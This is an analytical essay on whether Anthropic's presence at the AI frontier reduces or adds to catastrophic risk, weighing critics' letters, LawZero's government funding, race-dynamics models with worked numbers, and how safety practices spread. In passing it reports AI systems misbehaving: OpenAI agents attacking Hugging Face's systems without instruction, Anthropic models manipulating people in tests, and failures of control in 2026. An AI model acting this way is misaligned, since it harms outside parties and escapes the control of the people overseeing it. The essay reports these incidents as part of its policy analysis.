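Canada and Germany have committed money to LawZero without waiting for a disaster. In February 2026, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, alongside plans to make both countries less dependent on others' technology. On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced that the two governments would give it as much as 300 million Canadian dollars. In October, Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, put the commitment at more than $200 million, roughly the same sum in US dollars, and said LawZero had a plan to secure billions more.

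*Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing power in Canada. The funding makes LawZero much more likely to survive, but it is only about a five-hundredth of what Anthropic raised when it went public. It also gives two governments a great deal of influence over an organisation that chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from government pressure.

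Bengio would eventually like a coalition of countries to develop advanced AI together, so that no single company or government controls it. Such a coalition might well turn to LawZero after an accident that frightened people but left their governments working. It couldn't do so after a permanent loss of human control, so being the alternative helps only if a smaller disaster comes first. Even then, LawZero would need a working agent, because a government that dropped a risky supplier could get advice from the predictor but would still need a system to do the work.

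## The case that staying at the frontier for safety's sake makes things worse

In his October 2026 letter, Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He doesn't see LawZero as a complement to those companies' safety work, which he thinks isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of shipping the next model. If he is right, a careful company at the frontier could be adding more risk than it removes, and the world might be safer if it fell behind.

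Shaya Zarkesh makes a more detailed case in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026). He worked at Anthropic for nearly two years, first training models to operate computers and later leading a research infrastructure team. He left about three months before he published the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. He still believes that the company hires altruistic people and that Amodei cares immensely about the world, but he worries about where those good intentions have led.

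### How Anthropic's aim moved

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research (work that makes models more powerful) at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable.

The public record fits the beginning of this story. In *Core views* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it might prefer AI progress to slow enough to make the transition more manageable. It had also kept the first Claude off the market. In *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the statement, one commenter thought the company deserved a fair bit of credit for holding Claude back, since an earlier release would probably have brought in a lot of investment.

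By September 2026 Anthropic's position was very different. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He said this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. His account confirms that the company was using AI this way, but not that it thought the speed desirable. Zarkesh's claim about the company's attitude rests mostly on his own experience. The share filing lends it some support, since Mowshowitz reads the filing as putting recursive self-improvement at the core of the business plan.

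A company can have good reasons to change its aim. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models couldn't yet deceive people or act coherently on their own. Researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

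If so, whatever Anthropic did to speed up the field in its early years did little harm to safety. But the same reasoning implies that speed was very harmful in 2026, when Anthropic was at the frontier. It also considers only researchers. Governments could have used a slower 2023 to write laws, even if safety teams had nothing interesting to study.

### How confidence becomes a duty to lead

Zarkesh starts from the sincere belief of many Anthropic employees that the company is more likely than its competitors to do good. If they are right, keeping it ahead looks like a duty, and staff need a very strong reason to take any precaution that would make it lose the lead. He was disturbed by how strong that reason seemed to have to be.

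Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training. He said that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, agreed that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

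People inside and outside Anthropic agree about its motive, but that motive doesn't justify racing. If Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, it is better for Anthropic to lead a given race. But it may be better still for everyone to race more slowly, even if a less careful company leads.

Events in 2026 also made Anthropic's confidence in its own carefulness harder to defend. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet during tests. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. CA23, a critic of Anthropic, still considers its models obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's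 in ordinary behaviour. Both could be right, since a model that ordinarily behaves better can still do serious damage.

Zarkesh's most original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead. If Anthropic decided that OpenAI had become responsible, it would lose much of its excuse for racing. Individuals feel the same pressure, because people who take pride in their altruism find it painful to consider that their work may be harmful. Bengio admits to something similar, saying that for years he minimised colleagues' warnings so that he could keep doing research he loved.

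These admissions are good evidence that the temptation exists, but a belief can be true even if someone has a motive for holding it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it took safety too lightly, and the Hugging Face attack gave them a new reason to worry. Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical causes, according to IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), a Chinese news report on the letter.

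### The evidence for each harm

Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race, both by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, so the dispute is over how much. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 2024, a commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* argued that slightly better scores on a few tests, a year after GPT-4, did not speed up the race much. That was a fair defence of a company that was catching up, but it doesn't apply to one that has repeatedly held first place.

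Google released four models in seven weeks in late 2026, apparently under pressure. It had fallen behind OpenAI as well as Anthropic, so it would have needed to hurry even if Anthropic had never existed. Mowshowitz makes a more useful argument, based on Amodei's own footnote. If a company can get rivals to adopt good practices from second or joint first place, it gains less by being first, while its lead still makes everyone develop AI faster.

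A frontier developer can also speed up its rivals through distillation, in which a rival sends a large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the abilities from scratch, so each advance that Anthropic sells can also help its followers. In February 2026 Anthropic published evidence that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had distilled its models on an industrial scale, according to *Anthropic has solved alignment*, a LessWrong post from that week.

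That is good evidence that companies copied Claude, but not of how much time the copying saved them. Without Claude, they could have copied OpenAI's or Google's models, so Anthropic is responsible only for the extra help that Claude gave. This may be substantial for programming, where Claude has often been the strongest model, and close to nothing where another model was just as good. Anthropic also supports chip export limits, which hold Chinese developers back, so its overall effect could be to speed them up or slow them down.

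The weakening of Anthropic's own rules is much better documented. Besides the end of its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, Zarkesh mentions zero data retention, under which a supplier keeps no record of what a business customer sends to its models. Anthropic decided to stop offering it and then reversed the decision, which he attributes to competition. Keeping records presumably makes misuse easier to investigate, but customers who want secrecy can switch to another supplier.

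A commenter on *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* worries about what such pressure will do when the stakes are higher. The commenter expects a period when a training run might be dangerous but isn't clearly so, while a more dangerous competitor is still training. They don't see how racing to automate AI research makes sense unless Anthropic expects to have a lead it can use. Weaker rules reduce the benefit of having Anthropic at the frontier, but they don't by themselves show that its presence is harmful, because a company that drops a good rule is not necessarily worse than a rival that never had one.

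Zarkesh is most concerned that Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish" attitude to competitors and China has hampered cooperation. Any method of slowing the frontier will suit some companies better than others, and none will measure danger perfectly. Even with outside evaluators, each company will have to trust the others to keep to the spirit of any agreement. Anthropic will therefore always be able to find a reasonable objection to a proposal, and even Anthropic may not know whether it objects because the proposal is bad or because it would lose ground.

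His evidence that this has already happened is fairly thin. Zarkesh considers OpenAI's publication of its training losses an olive branch, and he complains that Amodei gave it only one sentence. IT之家 reports that he found this extremely dismissive. But dismissing a gesture is much less serious than blocking an agreement, and in September Amodei had proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk both supported his call to slow down (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). In November Amodei also welcomed the White House's steps towards an incident hotline with China.

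Some evidence supports Zarkesh. Mowshowitz thought that a leaked draft of an AI bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei has since written that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. On China, *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. China would have little reason to sign any agreement if it expected to be permanently outmatched.

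Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, is also a simpler explanation for the lack of a deal between American companies. Benton points out that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk liability under it. Better relations between Amodei and Altman wouldn't remove that risk.

### What the critics want instead

People who share much of this diagnosis recommend quite different things:

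- Bengio wants safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies and work on safer designs, at LawZero among other places.
- Benton wants outsiders to be able to see and check what the companies are doing, and he left to join METR.
- Zarkesh wants Anthropic to trust its competitors more and cooperate with them.
- Soares wants anyone who takes on the building of superintelligence to do everything possible to change the conditions that force the race.
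- Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, wants the companies to stop.

Bengio grants that people who stay have far more information and resources than the public. He rejects the argument that America must get to recursive self-improvement before China, and notes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use it morally. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to. He points out that the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control in 1946, and that the arms race undid the plan within a year. His letter is also a recruitment appeal, since he says LawZero and groups like it lack time and people.

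Benton has more hope for public pressure. He wants companies to disclose how fast their capabilities are growing and to report accidents and near misses. He also wants their safety frameworks to meet minimum standards, with independent assessors checking that they do. He thinks that even holding progress at its present pace could be a win, and that the technical means to do so are within reach. But he doubts that politicians will act while no one outside the companies can see the frontier.

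Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to influence AI for the better if it questions some of the beliefs that got it there. He doesn't ask it to close or give up its rank, and he would consider losing its influence over the frontier a waste. According to IT之家, he wants Amodei and Altman to talk more, and his former colleagues to meet people from the rest of the industry.

Nate Soares, posting as So8res, argues that a company that calls itself the safer racer also owes the public candour. He cites a September television interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Amodei turned to Coxon and insisted that Anthropic wasn't the main target of Coxon's concerns, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Soares writes that Amodei came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that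 high". Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, had just put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Soares has a good case about that interview, but Amodei is not generally silent about the danger. Bengio says that Amodei and Altman both gave speeches to the UN Security Council that autumn that were very similar to his own.

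CA23 interprets Anthropic's conduct as following a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, spend its lead on safety research, and then let AI improve itself rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a decisive step that permanently changes the world's situation. CA23 calls this strategy deeply flawed but allows that it is one of very few plans anyone has laid out in full, and that it might be the best one if the risk of misaligned AI were negligible. Anthropic exists in large part because of worry about misaligned AI, so this is an odd condition for it to depend on.

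In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first took Amodei to be proposing to slow to 50 km/h, but revised that to 85 after reading about Anthropic's two-week wait before using new models in AI research. He supposes, optimistically, that dangerous capabilities are still six generations of Claude away once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six two-week waits total 84 days, much less than the extra year or two that Amodei says would be valuable. Anthropic calls the wait a small first step, so the fairest criticism is of what it does next.

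These recommendations can conflict. If everyone who worries about safety left Anthropic, the company would lose the people most likely to push for the agreement Zarkesh wants. If Anthropic stopped alone, it would have less to offer in a negotiation over how fast all developers should go.

### What Anthropic's defenders can say

OpenAI and Google were building large models before Anthropic existed, and OpenAI set off the commercial boom with ChatGPT. OpenAI also seems to need little encouragement to hurry. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack on August 26, 2026. Two days later, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan's account of the company's press briefing.

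Critics can reply that OpenAI was hurrying because Anthropic was level with it. Some would also blame Anthropic's founders for earlier work, since Amodei and several of the others had worked at OpenAI on GPT-3, which persuaded other companies to take large language models seriously. That work makes the founders partly responsible for starting the race, but it doesn't follow that the race would end, or even slow down much, if they left it now.

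Amodei worries about authoritarian states, and he also argues that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits. He says that building it too fast is reckless, and presents Anthropic as a middle way. This position is a better answer to Häggström than to Zarkesh, who wants Anthropic to keep building but treat its rivals as possible partners.

A sudden withdrawal would also strengthen less careful firms. Most of Anthropic's customers would presumably move to OpenAI and Google. If CA23 is right that Claude is better behaved than OpenAI's models, many of those customers would end up with a worse-behaved system. Many of Anthropic's researchers would presumably move to the same two companies. Some staff would follow Benton to METR or join LawZero, but competitors would make plenty of offers to people who are good at making models more capable. Rivals could also buy the chips Anthropic no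 longer needed.

This is a strong objection to closing Anthropic but a weaker one to letting it fall behind. A company whose models trail the frontier can still sell them and pay a safety team. It would lose customers and recruits gradually, but if its slower pace let rivals ease off a little, that loss might be worth it. The objection also applies less to Bengio's appeal, because he asks individuals to take their skills to safety organisations rather than to OpenAI.

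Zarkesh credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research, working with politicians on regulation and doing an enormous amount to make people aware of the risks. He also praises it for making recent sacrifices without waiting for rivals. It brought in outside evaluators, delayed its next frontier pretraining run and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. But he still finds it hard to justify Anthropic's overall effect on the world.

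### Why the net effect is hard to measure

Nobody can settle the matter by observation, because that would mean comparing the actual race with one in which Anthropic never existed. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have felt less pressure and taken longer over each model. But it might also have hired Anthropic's researchers, won its customers and reached the same capabilities sooner, with no close rival to compare it unfavourably with. Events after 2021 fit either guess, because money, chips and better training methods were also speeding up the field.

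The benefits are just as uncertain. The blog post *Two Anthropics* points out that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but that large companies under similar regulatory pressure might have developed them independently. Someone who credits Anthropic with every similar policy while assuming that rivals would have raced anyway judges benefits and harms by different standards. Critics make the opposite mistake if they blame Anthropic for every fast release and treat every safety improvement as inevitable.

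The witnesses are not a random sample either. People who publish letters about leaving a company have usually concluded that something is wrong with it, and Zarkesh says few people leave Anthropic. Those who stay have salaries and often shares that depend on its success. Both groups' inside knowledge makes them useful sources on how Anthropic reasons, but neither has seen how OpenAI or Google would have behaved without Anthropic.

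Anthropic's delay at the end of November 2026 is a small test. If OpenAI and Google also slowed down, that would be some evidence that pressure from Anthropic had been speeding them up. But six weeks is short compared with the months companies spend preparing a frontier model, and both rivals had other reasons to change their plans, including the White House's December 31 deadline for hiring safety auditors.

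## Whose systems carry the risk: a simple model with numbers

We can't observe how the AI race would have gone without Anthropic, but we can calculate how much influence a careful developer would need over its rivals to make up for losing its place at the frontier. The answer depends on how the risks from different developers combine. If only the strongest system can cause a catastrophe, a careful developer in fifth place can help only by changing what the leader does. But if any capable system can cause one, there is also danger from a careless developer in fifth place.

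### How separate efforts combine

Economists have studied this problem in public goods such as flood defences, which protect people whether or not they helped to pay. They traditionally assumed that the amount of protection is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the result. For example, farmers who each maintain a stretch of the same river bank are protected only up to the height of the lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets the result, as when ten laboratories look for a vaccine and the public needs only the best vaccine they find.

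The rule also affects how hard people try. If a farmer neglects his stretch, his own land floods along with everyone else's, but a laboratory can leave the vaccine to the other nine. Hirshleifer concluded that people provide far too little under the best-shot rule and closer to enough under the weakest-link rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this pattern in experiments.

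All three rules apply to AI safety. A published safety technique is a best-shot good, because the leaders can copy the best one and ignore the rest. By Hirshleifer's reasoning, most developers will leave that work to others. Protection against terrorists is closer to a weakest-link good, since a terrorist can pick the model with the worst safeguards. Harm that grows with use is closest to a sum.

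Loss of control over the most capable system doesn't quite fit any of these rules. The outcome depends on one developer, as it does under the best-shot rule, but here it is the developer of that system, who may be the least careful.

### When only the winner's safety counts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of that last case, in which teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The chance of disaster is then 1 minus the winner's safety level, and the losers' safety levels don't affect it.

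Subtracting safety from capability means assuming that precautions slow a team down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes this trade-off for commercial developers.

Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 2. One takes every precaution and the other takes none. The careful team wins only if its capability is more than 1 higher than the careless team's, which happens 12.5% of the time. (On a square chart of the two capabilities, with an area of 4, the careful team wins in a triangle with an area of 0.5.) The other 87.5% of the time, the careless team wins and causes a disaster that the careful team's precautions do nothing to prevent.

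Real teams would adjust their precautions to the competition. Armstrong and colleagues therefore give each team a value of 1 for its own success, 0 for a disaster and 1 − *e* for a rival's success, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If nobody knows how capable anyone is, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster in the one race in *n* that the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

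*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1, both teams choose complete safety. With five teams instead, each chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

When the two teams in the race know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from zero to about 42%. The leader now chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity *e*, so when *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses 0.4. A careful developer can therefore make the leader less careful just by being close behind, even if its own system would have been harmless. If enmity fell to 0.5, the same leader would choose 0.8. Zarkesh hopes for roughly this effect when he asks Anthropic to trust its competitors more.

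The model understates careful teams' chances of winning because it ignores luck. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), the team with the lower score sometimes wins. How often depends on the race's "decisiveness", meaning how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. If two teams are equally capable, but one is completely careful and the other completely careless, the careless team always wins under the 2013 rules. Under the 2023 rules, the careful team wins 38% of the time if decisiveness is 0.5, and 12% if it is 2. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between a leading country and a lagging one, and there too, a country gains less by cutting corners when the technology is more uncertain.

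### Three developers

An invented example makes the three cases easier to compare. Developers A and B take ordinary precautions, and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if the outcome depends on its system. Developer C is careful and has a 2% chance.

| How the risks combine | With a larger role for C | With a smaller role for C |
|---|---|---|
| Only the leader's system matters | 7.3% if C leads a third of the time | 10% if C never leads |
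| Any system can cause the disaster | 20.6% if C is in the race | 19% if C is gone, 27.1% if an ordinary developer takes its place |
| Risk follows use | 7.6% if C has 30% of use | 9.6% if C has 5% of use |

The first row is a weighted average. Two-thirds of the time the leader carries a 10% risk, and a third of the time it carries a 2% risk. Rank matters most in this case. C could be profitable in second place for decades and the risk would still be 10%, unless C changed what A and B did.

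In the second row, the world is safe only if every system is. A and B both avoid disaster 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), which leaves a risk of 19%. C's good behaviour can't cancel a failure by A or B, so adding C can only raise the risk, here by 1.6 percentage points. To make up for that, C would have to cut A's and B's individual risks by about 9% each.

C looks much better if another ordinary developer would take its place. C lowers the risk by staying if the chance of that is above one in five, the ratio of C's risk to an ordinary developer's. In the real industry, Anthropic's departure would be more likely to strengthen OpenAI and Google than to make room for a new company.

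The second row also assumes that the developers' failures are unrelated, but they are probably related because developers use similar methods. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model this by making a flaw in one firm's technology more likely when its rival's technology has one. In the extreme case, A and B would always fail together, and C would fail only when they did. The total risk would then be 10% with or without C.

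In the third row, a developer's rank affects risk only through its sales. A developer whose models are a year behind could still have 30% of all use if they were cheap and dependable, so here staying in business reduces risk directly. But C needs a large share of use to reduce the risk much. With 30% it lowers the risk from 10% to 7.6%, and with 5% only to 9.6%. A and B would then have to become 21% safer to bring the risk down to 7.6%.

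### How much influence makes up for lost rank

When only the leader's system matters, the example has two break-even points. The first is that if C has fallen off the frontier, it must cut the risk from A and B by about 27%, from 10% to 7.3%, to do as much good as it would by leading a third of the time.

The other break-even point applies if C stays at the frontier and speeds up the race. Its presence then does net harm if it raises everyone's risk by more than about 36%, because 7.3% × 1.36 is about 10%.

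Neither figure depends on how dangerous AI is overall. If an ordinary developer's risk were 1% and C's were 0.2%, the break-even points would be the same. They depend only on how often C leads and on how its risk compares with its rivals':

cut needed from behind = share of time C leads × (1 − C's risk ÷ an ordinary developer's risk)

In the example, this cut is ⅓ × (1 − 0.2), or 27%. Risk would have to rise by 1 ÷ (1 − cut) − 1 to cancel C's benefit at the frontier.

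| C leads | C's risk compared with a rival's | Cut in rivals' risk needed from behind | Rise in everyone's risk that cancels C's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of the time | One-fifth | 27% | 36% |
| A third of the time | Half | 17% | 20% |
| Half the time | One-fifth | 40% | 67% |
| A tenth of the time | One-fifth | 8% | 9% |

A developer that rarely leads, or isn't much safer than its rivals, therefore loses little by falling behind. It also can't speed up the race much before it does more harm than good. Anthropic's critics and defenders disagree about both how often it leads and how much safer it is. Someone who thinks Claude is five times as safe as its competitors should tolerate much more acceleration than someone who thinks it is twice as safe.

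The two effects together can also justify falling back when neither would alone. Suppose C raises everyone's risk by 20% when it is at the frontier, and can cut its rivals' risk by 15% when it is behind. Both figures are below their break-even points in the first row of the table. But the risk is 8.8% with C at the frontier and 8.5% with C behind, so C should fall back.

Amodei would object that a leader influences its rivals too, and more strongly. If C made A and B 15% safer while leading a third of the time, without speeding anyone up, the risk would fall to 6.3%. C would have to make them 37% safer to reach the same risk from behind. The result depends more on the size of these influences than on anything else in the example, and estimating it requires evidence about how far careful practice spreads.

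### Which dangers fit which case

Choi and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic failures caused by wide adoption. These match the three rows of the first table fairly well.

Loss of control is closest to the leader-only case, at least if only an extremely capable system could escape its developer and stay free. But OpenAI and Anthropic both had smaller failures of control in the summer of 2026, so those failures were not confined to a single leader. If two or three developers are almost level, each of their systems might be strong enough to cause a catastrophe, and the second row of the table fits better.

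Misuse fits the any-system case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer determines the outcome. A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that is good enough and will answer. If Anthropic's model refuses, that protects people while it is the only model good enough, but not if an equally good one will answer. A developer behind the frontier never has the only model that is good enough, so its refusals don't provide this protection. But even a developer in fifth place can make matters worse, because its model might be good enough for the terrorist while being far from the best.

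The risk of systemic failure depends on which AI systems people use and how widely. Choi and colleagues give the example of banks or hospitals that all rely on a few AI systems, so that one bug disrupts them at once. Most such failures would not come close to causing mass death. But if every hospital used C, a single mistake by C could shut them all down. The simple average does not account for this risk, so it implies that the world would be safest if everyone used C.

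The case for staying at the frontier is therefore stronger for someone who worries mainly about one runaway system than for someone who worries mainly about engineered epidemics.

### What happens when rivals respond

In the example, A and B carry the same risk whatever C does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models developers that respond to each other. Three developers each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The dangers from all three add up, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins the others too. The race runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a developer that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

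Most of Gan's main inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are illustrations, not estimates. With those inputs, the three developers each spend half their computing power on capabilities, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. If one developer cuts its share almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. If all three cut their shares almost to zero, the risk falls to 6%. One developer's cut therefore achieves only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a rule for all three would.

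If one developer slows down, its rivals might not. When the developers are nearly level, the others slow down too only if the prize is large enough compared with what a surviving developer keeps whether it wins or loses. With three developers, the prize must be more than three times that amount, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up. In Gan's main scenario the ratio is exactly three, so a slight slowdown by one developer doesn't affect the others, although a drastic one does.

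The risk also rises with the number of developers. Gan calculates it at 53% with two, 75% with three and 81% with four. He sets up the comparison so that an extra developer adds no danger by itself. The whole increase therefore comes from everyone racing harder. This supports the critics who think Anthropic's presence speeds up the field. But all the developers in Gan's model take the same precautions, so it can't show what an unusually careful developer would do.

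*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more firms usually mean more risk, because each spends more on speed and less on safety. A cautious public developer is a partial exception, since its entry can sometimes improve welfare. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors work, explains that such a project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. It adds that one company's commitment to caution can also slow its rivals, if they believe it. LawZero is the closest example of such a developer, though it doesn't yet have a system that could compete.

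A follower may be able to race without adding danger. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a world where safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. The danger depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of that knowledge. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up, and the follower's racing adds no danger until then. When the danger is high enough, purely selfish firms won't both race forever, because a catastrophe would end their profits.

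*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In that model, a catastrophe hurts every firm equally no matter who causes it, so its size cancels out when a firm compares waiting with going ahead. The different conclusions depend on whether waiting makes a firm safer. It does for the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because nobody else is far enough ahead to cause the disaster. But a firm gains no such safety by waiting if its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system next week.

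Risk also depends on whether developers expect others to handle safety for them. In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the loser's precautions can matter as well as the winner's, since a lagging developer might run safety tests that help everyone. In their model, giving the loser more influence over safety makes less capable developers more careful, because their choices matter even if they lose. But each developer also gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, which tempts it to skimp. The second effect is stronger, so the race becomes more dangerous overall. A good follower may therefore fail to make the leaders safer, because they may rely on its precautions and take fewer of their own.

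C's 2% risk might not be fixed either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race became more likely to choose the unsafe option when they fell behind. They also tended to copy their opponent's choice from the previous round. If the pressure of staying at the frontier raised C's risk from 2% to 6%, its presence there would reduce the total risk by only half as much. The total would be 8.7% instead of 7.3%, and C could achieve the same total from behind the frontier by making A and B just 13% safer.

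## Whether careful practice spreads to rivals and into law

In the three-developer example, a careful developer that fell behind had to make its rivals 8% to 40% safer to do as much good as it had done at the frontier. Nobody has measured this for the real industry. But public records show who adopted which precaution and when, and for four practices the dates are clear enough to compare.

| Practice | Who moved first | Who followed |
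|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024, nine more companies by early 2026 |
| Running classifiers that block help with biological weapons | Anthropic published a method in early 2025; OpenAI put a similar monitor on a product that April | Anthropic switched on its own in May 2025, and some other companies have since done the same |
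| Letting outside evaluators work inside the company | Anthropic, which pledged it in September 2026 and had started by October 15 | OpenAI, which pledged it on September 12 and signed agreements on November 16 |
| Publishing training losses | OpenAI, November 22, 2026 | Anthropic, December 4, 2026 |

Every first mover in the table was at or near the frontier, and none was a year behind. Perhaps rivals ignore developers that far behind, or perhaps few such developers have tried anything a leader would want to copy. Four cases are too few to tell which.

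### Copying or coincidence

Anthropic has always hoped that its safety framework would spread. Anthropic (2026) writes in its announcement of version 3.0 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the original. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have followed Anthropic and say that many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

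But governments were also pressing companies to publish safety policies. The British government asked leading AI companies to set out theirs before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. Google DeepMind had published its framework a few days earlier, and most of the later adopters published theirs after the summit. The idea was not Anthropic's alone, either. METR, which then had another name, had been working on it and published its own account in the same month as Anthropic's first policy.

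Anthropic probably deserves a good deal of credit for the form of these documents and for showing that a company could publish one and keep its customers. The Seoul promise better explains the number of companies that have one than Anthropic's example does.

The classifiers are a harder case. These are separate models that read what users type and what the main model writes, and block anything that looks like help with a weapon. Anthropic built its classifiers to comply with its framework and switched them on in May 2025. OpenAI had put a monitor for biological risks on its o3 and o4-mini models five weeks earlier. OpenAI's framework also called for stronger safeguards as models became more capable in biology, so both companies were following their own rules as the same risk grew.

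OpenAI's monitor is an indirect benefit of Anthropic's example if OpenAI wouldn't have had such a framework without it. Otherwise, Anthropic may have contributed little more than a published technique. Either way, rivals didn't adopt the strictness along with the tool, since they use Anthropic's tighter biology safeguards as a selling point against it.

### Outside evaluators

The best evidence of direct copying comes from September 2026. In his first essay on pacing (slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026)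 reports that on September 12 Sam Altman responded to Anthropic's pledge by promising the same for OpenAI.

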